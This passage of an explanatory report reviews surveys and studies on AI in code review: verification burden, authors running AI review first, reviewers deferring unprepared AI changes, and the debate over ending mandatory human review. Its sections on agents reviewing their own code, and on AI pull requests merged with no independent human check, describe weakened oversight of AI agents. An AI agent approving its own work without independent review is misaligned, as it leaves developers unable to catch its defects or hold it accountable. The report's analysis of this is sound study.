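Wordy comments are the easiest of these problems to fix. 26% of respondents had used or seen instructions telling the AI to change the length, tone or format of its comments. Newman and colleagues found no strategy that developers used to avoid over-reliance, although the experiments with people suggest the worry is justified.

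Whoever has to act on AI comments also has to verify them. Of the respondents who had seen AI comments on changes they reviewed, 89% had checked whether the comments were valid or relevant. One engineer avoided running AI on colleagues' changes because that would mean taking responsibility for verifying everything it reported. Another had seen authors follow a plausible but wrong comment and introduce new problems.

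Respondents used AI more often to understand a change (79%) than to generate comments and choose which to post (46%). Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, reports in its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) that 66% of developers who had used AI to explain code rated it very or extremely effective for that task, compared with 47% of those who had used it for code review. Explaining code may be the more valuable use, because in the cost model a correct explanation that helps a person find defects faster reduces both checking time and escaped defects.

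### Moving the work to the author

Having authors run AI review before they ask a person to look was the AI practice respondents rated most helpful. Newman and colleagues estimated a 29% chance that a respondent would rank it first, compared with 20% for the next most popular choice, running several passes or agents. Similarly, the top strategy that doesn't depend on AI was expecting authors to review their own work before submitting it, which 27% put among their two most helpful.

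In the login example, the AI reviewer left three comments, one of them based on a misreading. If the comments arrive after the author submits the code, the human reviewer may check all three, ask for a fix and read the code again. If the author runs the tool before submitting, the author handles the comments and the reviewer sees only the corrected version. Most of the work of handling comments moves from the reviewer to the author, but the reviewer may not need to read the code a second time. The author may also dismiss the misreading faster, because they decided what the code should do.

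That advantage depends on the author understanding the change. In the survey, 49% said authors were unable to explain or justify a change more often than before AI-assisted coding, while 26% said less often. An author who passes every comment straight to an agent saves the reviewer little work, and the agent may make unnecessary edits. One engineering manager asks the team to run a review agent before submitting, then asks an AI on the company's platform the same question to check whether they did.

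Newman and colleagues also warn that authors and reviewers look for different things, so this step may not be enough to free reviewers to focus on design. Their ranking shows which practices people found helpful, but nobody measured whether total review time fell.

### Agents that review their own code

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, ran the survey that Kerner reports, and CodeRabbit sponsored it. Of the 377 respondents in the US and Europe, 325 completed it. Thirty-eight percent of respondents said review cycles had slowed since they adopted AI coding tools, and 25% said the cycles had sped up.

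This is consistent with the 68% in the Microsoft study who said AI made their reviews faster, because a review cycle includes time spent waiting and the LeadDev question covered everything that had changed since AI began writing code.

In the survey where 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on agents to review code those agents wrote, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% must have said yes to both, so self-review by agents often adds to human review rather than replacing it. The human review may be light, though. When asked how well they understood AI-generated code, 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests.

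CodeRabbit sells a reviewer that is separate from coding agents, so it benefits commercially from concern about agents checking their own code. The survey doesn't show whether organisations that rely on self-review let more defects through.

Respondents also disagreed about who is accountable when one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Forty-eight percent chose the person who requested the change, and 14 percent chose the person who approved it.

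### Refusing to start a review

Reviewers can also limit their work by turning away changes that aren't ready. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. Before reviewing one, 66.5% wanted the tests to pass, 56.9% wanted a clear description, and 41.8% looked for evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19.2% applied the same criteria no matter who wrote the change.

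Survey respondents said they would be less likely to accept a change without further explanation if AI had written it, even once the automated checks had passed. For code restructuring meant to leave behaviour unchanged, 52.3% were likely to accept a human-written version and 19.7% an AI-written one. For documentation, the figures were 85.4% and 66.9%. The true effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than these gaps, because the human version always came first and the wording of the AI question put more stress on human explanation.

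The study calls the missing preparation "reviewability debt", meaning the work left to the reviewer when a change arrives without a clear purpose, adequate tests or an owner. One respondent objected to changes that save the author ten minutes but take the reviewer an hour. Such a change adds 50 minutes of work overall, even though its author looks more productive.

A vague AI-generated description was the most common reason to defer a review, chosen by 64.9% of respondents. But a clear description is weak evidence of preparation when a model can write one in seconds. For newcomers' AI-authored changes, 82.4% of respondents rated a professional response to feedback as highly or extremely influential, compared with 23.4% for an active GitHub profile.

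When asked what they had started or stopped doing since AI-authored changes became common, 9% of respondents who gave a substantive answer described using AI to screen or triage changes, while 62.5% described more active checks of their own, such as running the code locally. Because the question was open-ended, the 9% figure probably understates how many use AI reviewers, but it suggests that many saw them as a minor change compared with the extra checking.

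### Two ways to review faster

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) draws on what practitioners had already published, so it can include explanations that survey designers might not think to ask about. The researchers collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, sampled 3,100 from 2025 and 2026, and used language models to label the claims in them. They then built, largely by hand, a causal theory with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

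Much of the theory depends on review depth, the attention a person gives to each change. More code means more reviews per person, which reduces depth, so reviews get faster but find fewer defects. Polished AI code also reduces depth because it looks safe, while scepticism towards AI code increases it. Shallow review makes later reviews worse because the reviewer learns less about the codebase.

AI review can make reviews faster by helping a person find the same defects in less time, or by letting changes through with little or no human reading. Only the first clearly reduces the work needed to verify a change. The 68% in the Microsoft study who reported faster reviews could include both cases.

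According to this theory, even careful reviewers gradually lose track of how the code works if they look only at design and intent, and this makes the code harder to maintain. In the Microsoft study, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards those higher-level concerns.

The theory offers hypotheses but does not test them. Its sources include vendors' marketing and perhaps AI-written text, and people with strong opinions are more likely to publish their views.

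Agarwal and colleagues built it after their own analysis of GitHub data gave no clear answer. Among merged agent pull requests, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, about the same as for pull requests written by humans. This fall may not mean that reviewers became more careful, because a study they cite by Yu and colleagues found individual reviewers approving more and commenting less over time. At the firm that doubled its output, the share of all pull requests with no human review rose.

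Even in their own data, agent pull requests got more independent review than human ones only if the developer who had asked the agent for the change counted as an independent reviewer. They got less if that developer counted as an author checking their own work, because in 40.1% of agent pull requests no one else examined the change.

### Should people still review every change?

*The End of Code Review* makes the fullest case for ending mandatory human review. It argues that agents can meet every goal of review at lower cost, and that human review slows delivery without giving real assurance, since people already approve agent-written code because it looks right and passes its tests. In support, it cites agents' success rate on SWE-bench, which rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years, and a 2015 paper in which Czerwonka and colleagues concluded that reviews at Microsoft rarely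 caught deep logical errors.

Neither result shows that agents catch the problems people would. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix a problem that someone has already described, while a reviewer has to notice problems nobody has reported. CRBugBench tests this more directly, but Claude Opus 5 missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. Evidence that human review is weak does strengthen the case for AI review, because it means an organisation loses less by dropping human review.

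The paper acknowledges that an agent may miss the kinds of security flaw it tends to write. It proposes specialised security reviewers for that problem. To reduce missed defects in general, it proposes that several independent agents must all agree before a change is approved. As the earlier worked example showed, adding reviewers in this way helps, but far less than it would if their errors were independent.

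Supporters of human review cite responsibility and security among their reasons, and Newman and colleagues give the same reasons for the rules at OWASP and Debian. Osmani also cites vendor figures in which pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3% and incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%. Osmani warns that the vendors sell into this market, and the figures don't show that missing reviews caused the incidents. Osmani uses agents to triage incoming pull requests, so supporting human judgement doesn't rule out using AI to help.

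The Microsoft study gives mixed support to Houck's argument that review spreads knowledge. Of the respondents, 62% agreed that review now felt less like mentoring and 19% disagreed. Responses showed no clear shift in its value for keeping up with the codebase, and one architect was reluctant to automate review because it was the main way to learn what was happening in the product. The teaching benefit may already be fading, but some reviewers still see the understanding they gain as a reason to read the code.

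Laycock, in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, objects to both mandatory human review and an AI substitute for it. If agents write ten times as much code and a senior engineer must inspect every line, a backlog builds up. But having an AI imitate the human reviewer keeps the same process without anyone asking what it was for. Laycock would still send some changes to a person, including those that cross a sensitive security boundary or could do widespread damage.

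*The End of Code Review* also reserves human review for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code, so the practical disagreement is mostly about ordinary changes. Limiting human review to risky changes requires someone to recognise them in advance, and 68% of respondents in the LeadDev survey said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes ship without human review. Engineers who ship risky changes without requesting human review lose the freedom to skip it until their record improves, but they lose it only after the risky change has shipped.
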